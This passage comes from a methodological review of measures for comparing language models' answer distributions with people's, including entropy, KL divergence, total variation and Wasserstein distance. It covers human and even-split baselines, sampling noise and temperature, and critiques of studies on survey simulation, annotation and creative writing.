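Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, give two reasons against reporting a distance alone. The choice of measure is arbitrary, since KL divergence depends on the direction of comparison and Wasserstein distance depends on the spacing of the options. It is also impossible to tell whether an intermediate value is large without a baseline.

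They propose a permutation test, which works as follows for the original library example, with 100 people and 100 model runs:

1. Compute a chi-squared statistic that compares each group's counts with what they would be if both groups had the same shares. Here it is 56.7.
2. Pool the 200 answers, shuffle them and deal them into two new groups of 100.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the shuffle many times. The shuffled values average about 4.
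4. Take the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. This is the p-value, and here it is practically zero.

The test doesn't depend on the chi-squared approximation, and it allows for sampling noise in both the human and model responses. Hong and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, on 498 OpinionQA questions that divide Americans. They told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as people from the Northeast. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions, compared with about 5% expected for a perfect model. Rejections were most common on the questions with the highest human entropy.

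The proposal works better against the objection about baselines than the one about arbitrary measures, because a test needs a statistic, which is itself a measure of difference. The chi-squared statistic ignores the order of the options. Hong and colleagues also report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on order because it uses the largest gap between cumulative shares.

The share of rejected questions also depends on sample size. A larger group of respondents makes the same mismatch easier to detect, so a model can fail more questions for one group than another while being equally far from both. Hong and colleagues' results are good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo did not match these groups, but a rejection rate doesn't measure how large the mismatch was.

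### Comparing people with people

The divergence between people and a model is easier to interpret when compared with a human baseline. To get this baseline, the researcher splits the respondents into two random groups and measures the divergence between them.

Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, used a divergence measure to evaluate models that label passages from speeches. The labels record whether a speaker expresses solidarity with migrants, opposes it, does both or does neither. A finer scheme of ten labels also records the grounds for the position. For each passage with at least three human labels, the researchers compared the distribution of those labels with the votes of an ensemble of three open-weight models. They also scored single models, treating each model's answer as 100% of its distribution.

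| Compared with people's labels | Total variation, ten labels | Total variation, four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble's labels shuffled between passages | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The ensemble is 0.49 away from people, and people are 0.45 away from each other, so the ensemble looks nearly as close to people as they are to one another. Without that comparison, 0.49 would look poor, since about half of the votes would have to change. Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement.

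That conclusion is too generous because the comparisons involve different numbers of votes. Suppose four annotators label a passage that 60% of all possible annotators would label "solidarity" and 40% would label "none".

| Comparison | Expected total variation |
|---|---|
| Two annotators with the other two | 0.36 |
| A model that states 60% and 40%, with all four | 0.21 |
| Three votes with the same 60/40 chances as people's, with all four | 0.30 |
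| A model that always answers "solidarity", with all four | 0.40 |

The human baseline of 0.45 is high because each side has only two votes. An ensemble that voted exactly as people do would score below it, so the ensemble's 0.49 is worse than its closeness to the baseline suggests. The scoring also accounts for part of GPT-5's disadvantage, because a single answer can never match a divided group. With four labels, where people agree more, GPT-5 and the ensemble are practically tied, and both are much further from people than people are from each other.

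The models are far closer to people than the shuffled labels are, so the models have at least picked up real differences between passages.

A human baseline should therefore use the same number of answers as the model comparison, or the researcher should calculate the difference that sample size makes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored a held-out fifth of its 263 human respondents as though they were simulated. This group reached only about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, so a model with a score of 0.80 would be close to the practical maximum. But the comparison isn't fully matched, because the held-out group had 53 people and each set of simulated respondents had 100.

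Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to state how 1,000 members of a group would answer, which removes most of the sampling noise on the model's side. They calculated that a perfect model would then have an expected total variation distance of about 0.15 from a sample of 20 people who split evenly over four options, and about 0.07 from a sample of 100. Comparing two halves of the same human sample doubles these figures, because each half has only half the people and both are noisy.

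Sampling noise nearly led the researchers to a false finding. In the raw data, models did worst on groups with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, which fitted earlier claims that models struggle with people who defy stereotypes. But surveys include few people from such groups, so their measured distributions are noisy. The raw distance for Republican atheists was 0.277, of which the researchers attributed 0.099 to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. Across all groups, models no longer did worse on unusual combinations once noise was subtracted.

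### Comparing the model with an even split

Another yardstick is the distance between people and someone who knows nothing about them and spreads their answers evenly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing simulations of human behaviour, turn it into a score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split))

A perfect match scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything further from people's answers than an even split scores below 0. On the library question, the even split is 0.30 from people's answers. The close match, at 0.05, scores 83. The original model, which said "agree" 80 times out of 100, is at 0.50 and scores −67. The best of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested scored 40.8 overall.

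The formula divides by zero when people are evenly split, and it is unstable near that point. If people's shares are (0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.18), the even split is only 0.02 away from them, and a model that is 0.05 away scores −150.

Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the distance between people and the even split, averaged over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.30, the model that was 0.05 away scores 83 instead of −150. But scores on single questions then no longer measure improvement over an even split. An even split scores 0 on average over the dataset, but it would score 100 on a question where people are evenly divided and −167 on a five-option question where they are unanimous.

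An even split is an easy baseline to beat. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares simulated and real survey answers under 12 promotional conditions, adds a stricter one, the human answers pooled over all conditions. A model that can't beat this baseline may reproduce the general pattern of people's answers, but it hasn't been shown to predict how they respond to a particular promotion.

Sampling noise limits this score as well. With only 30 people answering the library question, even a perfect model would typically score below 60.

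### Is a detectable difference an important one?

A significance test checks whether chance could explain a difference, not whether the difference matters. Suppose a population is split 50/50 on a yes/no question and a model gives 52/48, a KL divergence of 0.0012 bits. A test with 1,000 people would usually miss this difference and one with 10,000 would usually detect it, although the model's error is the same. Whether two percentage points matter depends on the question, since they could decide a referendum but hardly matter for a question about library hours.

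Small samples cause the opposite mistake. With ten people and five options, the 5% threshold is 0.68 bits. A model that picks options at random is 0.31 bits from the library answers, so it would pass the test more often than not. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a match. To argue that a model is close enough, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a distance would matter, then check that the whole range of plausible distances lies below it.

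The number of people needed depends on the smallest divergence the study must detect. For a five-option question and a known model distribution, about 90 people are enough to detect a true KL divergence of 0.10 bits four times out of five. Detecting 0.01 bits as reliably takes about 860 people.

Some studies recommend far fewer people per item, but for other purposes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* trained models on the labels of 3 to 100 people per item, with three possible labels. Ten people per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence. The correlation between human and model entropy needed 20 to 50 people because, according to the study, it depends more on minority labels. In training, errors on individual items can average out over about 2,000 items, but ten people would be too few to judge a model on a single question.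 *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) recommends 20 people per item for estimating how polarised annotators are, and found that adding more made little difference.

Detecting rare opinions requires a large sample. If 1% of the population holds a view, a survey needs 299 people for a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it. A smaller survey is more likely to miss the view, and a model that never expresses it may then look like a perfect match.

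## What did studies find when they reported both entropy and a divergence?

Some studies compare the entropy of human and model answers and also compute the divergence between them, so they can test whether a closer match in entropy goes with a closer match in answers. Most also vary the model's temperature, because raising it is the simplest way to make a model's answers as varied as people's.

### What can temperature change?

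Applying a temperature of T raises every option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 spread the answers more evenly across the options, and temperatures below 1 concentrate them on the most likely ones. The order of the options from most to least likely stays the same at every temperature.

Suppose people give the skewed answers to the library question, (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). One model ranks the options in the same order as people but is overconfident. Its probabilities are people's shares squared and rescaled, about (0.56, 0.32, 0.08, 0.04, 0.01). A second model has the same probabilities in reverse order, so it is equally confident but favors the options people choose least. Both models have an entropy of 1.51 bits, 0.50 bits less than people's.

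| Temperature | Entropy gap, either model (bits) | Forward KL, right order (bits) | Forward KL, reversed order (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 4 | +0.22 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited (even split) | +0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Doubling the temperature makes both models' entropy equal to people's. The first model's answer distribution then matches people's exactly, while the second model's is the reverse of people's, with a forward KL of 1.37 bits.

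The second model's forward KL has fallen by more than half, but only because the model assigns less probability to its wrong answers. Forward KL keeps falling as the temperature rises further, and is lowest when all five options are equally likely, so a researcher who tuned the temperature to minimise it would end up with a model that has no preference among the options. Tuning to match entropy would mean stopping at a temperature of 2, where the model's answers still oppose the public's.

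The rule about order applies to a single set of token probabilities. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, temperature also changes the reasoning, so a different answer can become the most common. The order can also change when several wordings count as the same answer. If one answer has a probability of 40% and another has two wordings with 30% each, the second answer is more common at a temperature of 1, but the first is more common as the temperature approaches 0.

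### Does a higher temperature bring models closer to people?

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They trained it to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then compared its probabilities with human labels for about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair. ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. For each pair, they computed the absolute entropy gap and the total variation distance.

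| Average over sentence pairs | RoBERTa | RoBERTa at temperature 2 | Perfect copy of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Labels in the same order as people's | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Raising the temperature cut the entropy error by 30% but the total variation by only 15%. The share of pairs with the labels in the right order stayed at 62%, because temperature doesn't change the order of the labels. For the same reason, ties aside, no temperature could have produced an exact match on the other 38%.

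The average entropy gap went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model's answers went from more concentrated than people's to more spread out. Total variation also changed unevenly, with fewer pairs showing very large errors but fewer showing almost none.

Baan and colleagues chose the temperature of 2 to minimise calibration error, not to make the model as similar to people as possible. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives its top label a probability of 80%, that label should be the one most people chose on 80% of such items. Their main argument is that minimising calibration error is the wrong goal when people disagree. A perfect copy of the human distribution always ranks the majority label first, so it always counts as right, but its confidence is below 100%, so it has a higher calibration error than RoBERTa. They also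 picked the temperature on the test data, so the fall in calibration error is a best case.

To judge the size of the remaining errors, they drew 20 of the 100 human votes on each pair and scored them against all 100, as if they were scoring a model's predictions. They did this twice and compared how the errors were distributed across pairs. The KL divergence between the two sets of human errors was 0.004. Between human errors and RoBERTa's it was 0.688, and the higher temperature reduced it only to 0.611. This baseline slightly understates human error because the 20 votes were among the 100 they were scored against. Votes from 20 new people would have been about a fifth further from the 100 on average, which is far too little to explain the difference between humans and RoBERTa.

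Baan and colleagues mistakenly describe total variation as a proper scoring rule, but with 100 votes per pair the error makes little difference to these results.

Raising the temperature also brought newer models only a little closer to people. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people from a list of 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. Four language models labelled every comment ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' labels and people's labels fell with every increase in temperature. From temperature 0 to 1, it fell from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.547 to 0.454 for Qwen3-8B.

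They then pooled each model's answers and tried to correct them, fitting each correction on four-fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. One correction used a single temperature for all comments. Another, called isotonic regression, learned a separate adjustment for each emotion, so it could change the order of the labels.

| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence, uncorrected | After fitting a temperature | After adjusting each emotion |
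|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.471 |

Fitting a temperature reduced the divergence by 1% to 4%, while adjusting each emotion separately reduced it by 12% to 14% for three models. Those three chose disapproval and annoyance too often and neutral too rarely. A temperature can't correct this because it can't move probability from disapproval to neutral without changing the other labels. Qwen's errors were more balanced across emotions, so there was less to correct, and adjusting each emotion made it slightly worse.

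The absolute values are harder to interpret, because even a perfect model would be some distance from the labels of three to five people. The sample also overrepresents comments on which no two annotators agreed (25%, against 6% in the full dataset). If each annotator picks one label, the human entropy on those comments depends only on the number of annotators (1.58 bits for three people and 2.32 bits for five).

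### Equal entropy, different answers

Pavlovic and Poesio plotted GPT-3.5-turbo's entropy against the annotators' for 101 texts from each of their three datasets of possibly offensive or abusive messages, and coloured each point by the distance between the two distributions. On a few texts, both entropies were 0.5 but the probabilities were far apart. They explained that entropy stays the same when probabilities swap places, and warned that it can mislead when used alone.

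On a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.5 nats corresponds to a four-to-one split, which is a common result with five annotators. The split can be either 80/20 or 20/80. If the model and the annotators both have this entropy but their distributions differ, the model favors the answer that most annotators rejected, and the total variation distance is 0.6. If the annotators are unanimous and the model always gives the opposite answer, both entropies are zero and the total variation distance is 1.

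Pavlovic and Poesio don't count these cases, and there is too little data to count them reliably. Most texts had two to six annotators, and the researchers sampled the model only ten times per text.

When the answers are words instead of yes or no, many more distributions have the same entropy. *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?* (Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle, 2026) used 3,085 English and 476 German sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with a final word. Psychologists use the entropy of such completions to measure how predictable a sentence is. GPT-4o matched human entropy best of the models tested, but the result depended strongly on the prompt and on how the researchers obtained the model's distribution. Token probabilities gave the smallest average error, while repeated sampling better reproduced how much entropy varied between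 sentences.

This comparison of entropies can't show that GPT-4o chose the same words as people. The researchers also encouraged variety by telling GPT-4o to imitate 100 people from different backgrounds and to "be diverse and creative", and by setting the temperature to 1.5. Such settings can bring the entropy closer to people's even if nobody would use the additional words.

The study also estimated how many people are needed for a stable entropy estimate. For 90% of sentences, 81 responses were enough in English and 111 in German. An estimate counted as stable when one more response changed the average entropy by less than 0.005 bits, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. Entropy estimated from n responses is too low by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, so the shortfall is about n times the change from one more response. At 81 responses, an estimate that only just meets the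 criterion could still be about 0.005 × 81 = 0.4 bits too low. For the token probabilities, OpenAI's interface reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, so entropy calculated from them can't exceed 4.32 bits.

### When entropy and divergence prefer different methods

In Pavlovic and Poesio's averages, entropy and total variation conflict in a second way: they rank the methods differently on the dataset where annotators disagreed most. Pavlovic and Poesio don't discuss this.

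| Method (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Average entropy error | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Sampling, temperature near 0 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Stated percentages have a lower entropy error than sampling at the two lower temperatures, but by far the highest total variation of any method. Sampling at a temperature of 2 does best on both measures here, but adding variety makes the match worse when people are nearly unanimous. In the dataset where annotators agreed on 86% of texts, raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 doubled the entropy error from 0.08 to 0.16 and increased total variation from 0.08 to 0.10.

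Liu and colleagues found that a model's stated percentages often have a different top answer from its token probabilities. To keep the best features of both, they took a weighted average of the two distributions. They chose the weights so that the top answer would usually be the one with the highest token probability, while the rest of the distribution stayed close to the stated percentages.

They tested this on six models and three datasets: 100 divisive US survey questions, 235 questions about whether people would read a particular book, and 100 questions where countries disagree. The models had to answer as members of a given group, such as Democrats or people from a particular country.

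| Distribution | Average normalised entropy | Average total variation from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | – |
| Token probabilities | 0.32 | about 51% |
| Stated percentages | 0.85 | 28.8% |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.73 | 33.8% |

Both columns cover the same six models, three datasets and group instructions, so they can be compared directly. The 51% figure follows from the paper's overall scores for token probabilities. An appendix gives the weighted average's entropy as 0.70 instead of 0.73, but either value is closer to people's entropy than the 0.85 for stated percentages.

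Liu and colleagues write that the weighted average "almost perfectly matches" human entropy, but the average is further from people's answers than the stated percentages are. The library question shows how this can happen. Suppose a model states (0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10), while its token probabilities put everything on "agree". Giving the token probabilities a weight of 20% produces (0.24, 0.44, 0.12, 0.12, 0.08). The entropy gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.03 bits, but the total variation distance from people rises from 0.10 to 0.19. The entropy gap shrinks because the stated distribution is slightly too flat and the token probabilities are too concentrated, so their entropy errors offset each other. The distance rises because the stated distribution already had too little probability on "strongly agree", and averaging lowers it further.

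Averaging entropy over questions can also make a model look closer to people than it is. If people's normalised entropy is 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another, a model with 0.6 on the first and 0.9 on the second has the same average but differs from people by 0.3 on both.

Liu and colleagues wanted a distribution that also reflects what the model would answer if asked directly, not just one as close as possible to people's responses. They succeeded in this, as the top answer agreed with the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages. An added distance from people of five percentage points of total variation may be acceptable in return, but the close match in entropy isn't evidence that the method avoided it.

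They also tried raising the temperature of the token probabilities, which leaves the top answer unchanged. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on the US survey questions, raising it from 0 to 2 reduced the average total variation from 61% to 47%. The weighted average was 33% or less on the same questions.

### Why did Mongolia rank second?

A divergence can also mislead when people's answers are close to an even split. Liu and colleagues used the World Values Survey to rank 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. This time, the model did not have to imitate any group. They measured the match with the alignment score based on Wasserstein distance. Mongolia came second, ahead of every English-speaking country except the United States, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

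This is because Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's stated percentages. An even split, which requires no knowledge of any country, scores 0.863 for Mongolia but 0.800 for the United States.

| Country | Model's alignment score | Even split's alignment score | Share of the even split's distance that the model removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
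| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column uses an even split as the zero point, as SimBench does. The United States and Mongolia have nearly the same raw score, but the model does much better than an even split for the United States and only slightly better for Mongolia.

Liu and colleagues instead replaced the stated percentages with their weighted average, and Mongolia fell to tenth place. Across the six models, it dropped by 11.3 places on average, more than any other country. The drop alone doesn't prove that the new ranking is better, because concentrating a model's answers usually lowers its score for a country with evenly spread opinions, whatever the model knows. The researchers therefore checked the scores against a quiz about everyday culture in 11 of the countries. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the new alignment scores had a higher correlation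 with the models' quiz results than the old scores did. That supports the new ranking, but the 12 comparisons all involve the same 11 countries, and Mongolia isn't one of them.

An even split across the answer options can match people's responses more closely than a capable model does. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked about 798 adjective-noun combinations, such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd or a homemade cat is still a cat. They compared people's ratings on a five-point scale with the models' token probabilities.

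| Source of the answers | Jensen-Shannon divergence, adjectives like "fake" | Jensen-Shannon divergence, adjectives like "useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Even split | 0.20 | 0.46 |

People disagree widely about fake things, so an even split of answers was closer to theirs than the answers of the two models that did best overall. Llama 2, an older model that often answered "unsure", also did well on these items. On adjectives like "useful", where nearly everyone says yes, the order was reversed. Ross and colleagues didn't report entropy, but the even split served a similar purpose by showing how much of a good score a model could get just by spreading out its answers.

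### Where did both measures agree?

Entropy and divergence led to the same conclusion when models' responses varied much less than people's. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) adapted 210 everyday inferences from COPA, an older test of commonsense reasoning. In one, "A drought occurred in the region" is followed by "The crops perished". For each inference, 25 to 30 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely the second event was as a result of the first. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (all since superseded), each gave 30 ratings per inference.

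The researchers measured spread with differential entropy and similarity with Wasserstein distance. They preferred Wasserstein distance to KL divergence because people and models may use different parts of the scale. They also had 30 new people rate 30 of the inferences, which gave them a human baseline for both measures.

Gemini 3's ratings had lower differential entropy than people's on all 210 inferences, and the other models' ratings almost never had higher entropy than people's. Wasserstein distances between models and people were also far larger than those between the two groups of people. The models were closest to people on inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely, and furthest from them on those in between, where people disagreed most and the models rarely gave middling ratings. The distance between the two groups of people was not larger on those inferences.

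The two measures agree here, but low entropy means only that a model's ratings vary too little, while a large Wasserstein distance can also mean that they are centred in the wrong place. If people's ratings average 50 and a model's average 20, the Wasserstein distance is at least 30 points, even if the model's ratings have the same entropy as people's.

In practice, the researchers could not correct the entropy either. On the 30 inferences with a human baseline, higher temperatures made the ratings more varied and brought some models' ratings closer to people's. But models often began producing endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Giving the model a different persona for each rating helped only slightly. Pooling the ratings of all eight models reduced the Wasserstein distance, though not to the human level.

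Kamath and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6, which usually gave the same rating all 30 times. They report an average differential entropy of −0.67 for it at medium reasoning effort, but left it out of the main comparison because they couldn't tell whether it had reasoned at all. When all ratings are identical, the true differential entropy is minus infinity, so any finite value depends on how the researcher estimates the distribution. Wasserstein distance doesn't have this weakness, because it is then the average distance between people's ratings and the model's single rating.

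The two measures also agree in the emotion study. Inoshita and colleagues tested four language models and a version of RoBERTa trained on the same dataset of human labels, and calculated how strongly each model's entropy correlated with people's across comments. Ranking the five models by this correlation gives the same order as ranking them by Jensen-Shannon divergence, with RoBERTa first and Claude Haiku 4.5 last. But the correlations of the four language models are so close, between 0.20 and 0.24, that their order could be due to chance. Their divergences range from 0.45 to 0.59, with Qwen clearly separated from the other three.

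Five of these studies report both kinds of measure. In two of them, Pavlovic and Poesio's and Liu and colleagues', entropy ranked two methods in the opposite order from the divergence. In Baan and colleagues' study, both measures showed an improvement, but entropy made it look about twice as large. In the remaining two, entropy led to the same conclusion as the divergence. The reversals all involved stated percentages, whose spread was fairly close to people's. When a method was much too concentrated, as token probabilities were in Liu and colleagues' study, both measures ranked it last.

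Five studies are too few to estimate how often entropy misleads in general, and averages don't show how often it misleads on single questions. Finding that out would require counting the questions with a small entropy gap but a large divergence. Pavlovic and Poesio's "a few" is the closest any of the five comes to such a count.

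## When is entropy still the right measure?

Entropy is the better measure when no human distribution exists, when variety is the thing being studied, or when a researcher needs to know whether a model's answers vary too little or too much. In all the studies that reported both kinds of measure, by contrast, the researchers had human answers and wanted to know whether a model gave the same ones.

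### No human answers to compare with

A divergence needs two distributions. If a researcher asks a model for a random first name or a fictional biography, the model's distribution may be the only one available, because nobody knows what the ideal distribution would be.

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) defined the error as the KL divergence from a target distribution when they could list the valid outputs and knew the distribution they wanted. Otherwise, they used entropy and coverage, the number of different outputs in a fixed number of runs. They asked three models 1,000 times for a random number from 1 to 10 and 1,000 times for a random English first name. They then trained the models on an even spread of numbers or on 200 real names, and asked again.

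| Model | Entropy of numbers, before and after (bits) | Entropy of names, before and after (bits) | Different names, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.67, 3.29 | 4.60, 8.21 | 170, 442 |
| Llama 2 | 1.54, 3.30 | 4.67, 8.41 | 129, 490 |
| Mistral | 2.71, 3.32 | 5.80, 8.34 | 225, 479 |
| Reference | 3.32 | 9.28 | 714 |

The reference for numbers is an even split. Entropy works as well as a divergence here, even though the target is known, because only the even split has the maximum entropy. Entropy also stays finite, whereas a forward KL computed from the untrained models' runs would be infinite because none of them produced all ten numbers in 1,000 runs.

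Entropy leaves out more for names, where the reference is a sample of names given to US babies in 2022. Gemma answered "Anya" about 40% of the time, a name that never appears in the reference sample. Gemma's entropy would be the same if its favourite were the most popular name in the country. The table also understates how far the models' entropy is from the reference's. A sample of 1,000 can't have an entropy above 9.97 bits, and the reference is much closer to that limit than the models are, so its entropy is probably underestimated the most.

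*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) applies the same approach to newer models. It reports the entropy deficit, which is the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, or equivalently the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, lowered the entropy of number choices in every pair of untuned and tuned models, sometimes until the tuned model always gave the same number. That number differed between models and couldn't be predicted from the untuned version. Because the deficit only measures how strongly a model favors some numbers, a researcher has to look at the distribution to see which ones it favors.

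When there is no reference, entropy also rewards nonsense, because a model that produces random characters never repeats itself. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) address this in a measure for free text. A second language model is given the responses to a prompt one after another, and the researchers record how poorly it predicts the last one, which is easy to predict if the responses are all alike. They then multiply the result by a coherence term, which is low when the individual responses look implausible. With Qwen2.5-3B as the second model, pure noise scored 0.05, below a set of near-identical responses at 0.09. The correction is only partial, since a set of scrambled responses scored 0.29, above a varied, coherent set at 0.19.

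The developers of OLMo-2-7B released a copy of the model from each stage of training, and the score fell at every stage after the first. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested OLMo-2 on tasks with a known target, so it could use total variation distance, which rose from 0.24 for the untuned model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 at the three later stages. The tasks were different, but it is reassuring that the stages fall in the same order whether or not the measure uses a target.

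### Variety as the question

Entropy suits studies of how varied people's and models' output is, whatever it contains. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the wording of people's and models' answers on two sentence-completion tasks and a word-association task. People had the highest normalised entropy on both sentence tasks, but one version of Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature scored higher on word association. People were only average on Simpson concentration, the probability that two randomly drawn words are the same, because they used a broad vocabulary but also shared some very common associations. Entropy ignores any order among the options, which is not a problem here because words have no inherent order. However, it also ignores meaning, so "beach" and "seaside" count as being as different as "beach" and "museum".

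Entropy is harder to measure for fiction because each story has one writer, and so only one human continuation. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) used surprise instead. Each of 28 models read the beginning of a professionally written story, such as one from *The New Yorker*, and wrote the next sentence. Sui used the same model to measure the average surprise per token of its own sentence and of the writer's. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising.

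The ratio of two to four compares a cross-entropy with an entropy, so it doesn't show that human writing is two to four times as varied. Sui's conclusion nevertheless describes the models as having that much less entropy. A model's average surprise at its own text is its entropy, while its average surprise at human text is a cross-entropy, which equals the human entropy plus the forward KL. In the library question, if people give the skewed answers and a model gives the mirror image, the two are equally varied, with an entropy of 2.01 bits each. But the model's average surprise at people's answers is 2.01 + 1.37 = 3.38 bits, or 1.7 times its surprise at its own.

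Sui anticipated the problem and had an independent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, score sentences by the authors and four of the models. The ratio shrank to between 1.02 and 1.16. A measure of how much the preceding story helps to predict the next sentence held up better. For *The New Yorker*, the preceding story made the authors' sentences less surprising by 1.9 bits per token and the models' sentences by 2.5 to 2.8 bits. So there is decent evidence that the models' sentences follow more predictably from what came before, but much weaker evidence that they are less surprising in general.

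Instruction tuning widened the original gap for most models. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma-3-4B but hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. This comparison has the same weakness, because tuning can raise the ratio by lowering the model's entropy or by moving its style away from the author's.

### Sorting questions by disagreement

Entropy can also measure how much people disagree on a question. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions in SimBench by the normalised entropy of people's answers to see where instruction tuning helps. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On the questions where people agreed most, tuning raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The gain fell as human entropy rose, reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and was negative beyond that. The correlation was −0.942 for averages over groups of questions,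 and single questions would follow the trend less closely.

They then used a mediation analysis to separate the effect of tuning that works through lower model entropy from the rest of its effect. Lower entropy accounted for a loss of 1.74 points and the rest for a gain of 6.46, which they attribute to better instruction-following. They explain the loss by arguing that a base model learns by minimising forward KL, which favours covering every common answer, while the later training is closer to minimising reverse KL, which favours one highly rated answer.

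Two features of the method complicate this result. First, Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because each method suited that type of model best. The 6.46 points may therefore partly reflect the difference in method. Second, the SimBench score favours evenly spread answers when people are divided. Suppose a base model always spread its answers evenly across the options, and its tuned version was always 0.2 away from people in total variation. The gain from tuning would fall as human entropy rose and become negative on the most divided questions, even though the base model's answers contained no information about people.

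SimBench's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and its best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has long been superseded. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer pairs and used both methods on every model. It used 59 economics questions from a US survey, asked for the whole public and for six groups such as Democrats or Protestants. For the sampled answers, models replied in free text and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options.

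| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

These are average total variation distances from people, and an even split would score 0.27. Within each method, tuning makes sampled answers much worse, even at a temperature of 1.5, but makes little difference to stated percentages. By total variation, the base models' sampled answers are hardly closer to people's than an even split is. They are clearly closer by Wasserstein distance (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for an even split), so their errors tend to fall on neighbouring options. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not sort the questions by entropy, so SimBench's break-even point of 0.8 has not been tested on these models.

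Whether models match people less closely on divided questions also depends on the prompt. In earlier work, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's Wasserstein distance from people grew with human entropy, and Inoshita and colleagues found that Jensen-Shannon divergence rose steadily for four language models as annotators disagreed more. But in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona for each participant in four US and German surveys and found that the models came closer to people on the most divided questions than on the least divided ones. Without personas, the models did better on the least divided questions, probably because a model's default answer tends to be the majority's.

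Part of the result with personas comes from the measure itself. The Jensen-Shannon distance from an even split over five options can't exceed 0.78, whereas the distance from a unanimous answer can reach 1. This difference in range can't explain why the pattern reversed when the researchers removed the personas.

### Measuring disagreement on an ordered scale

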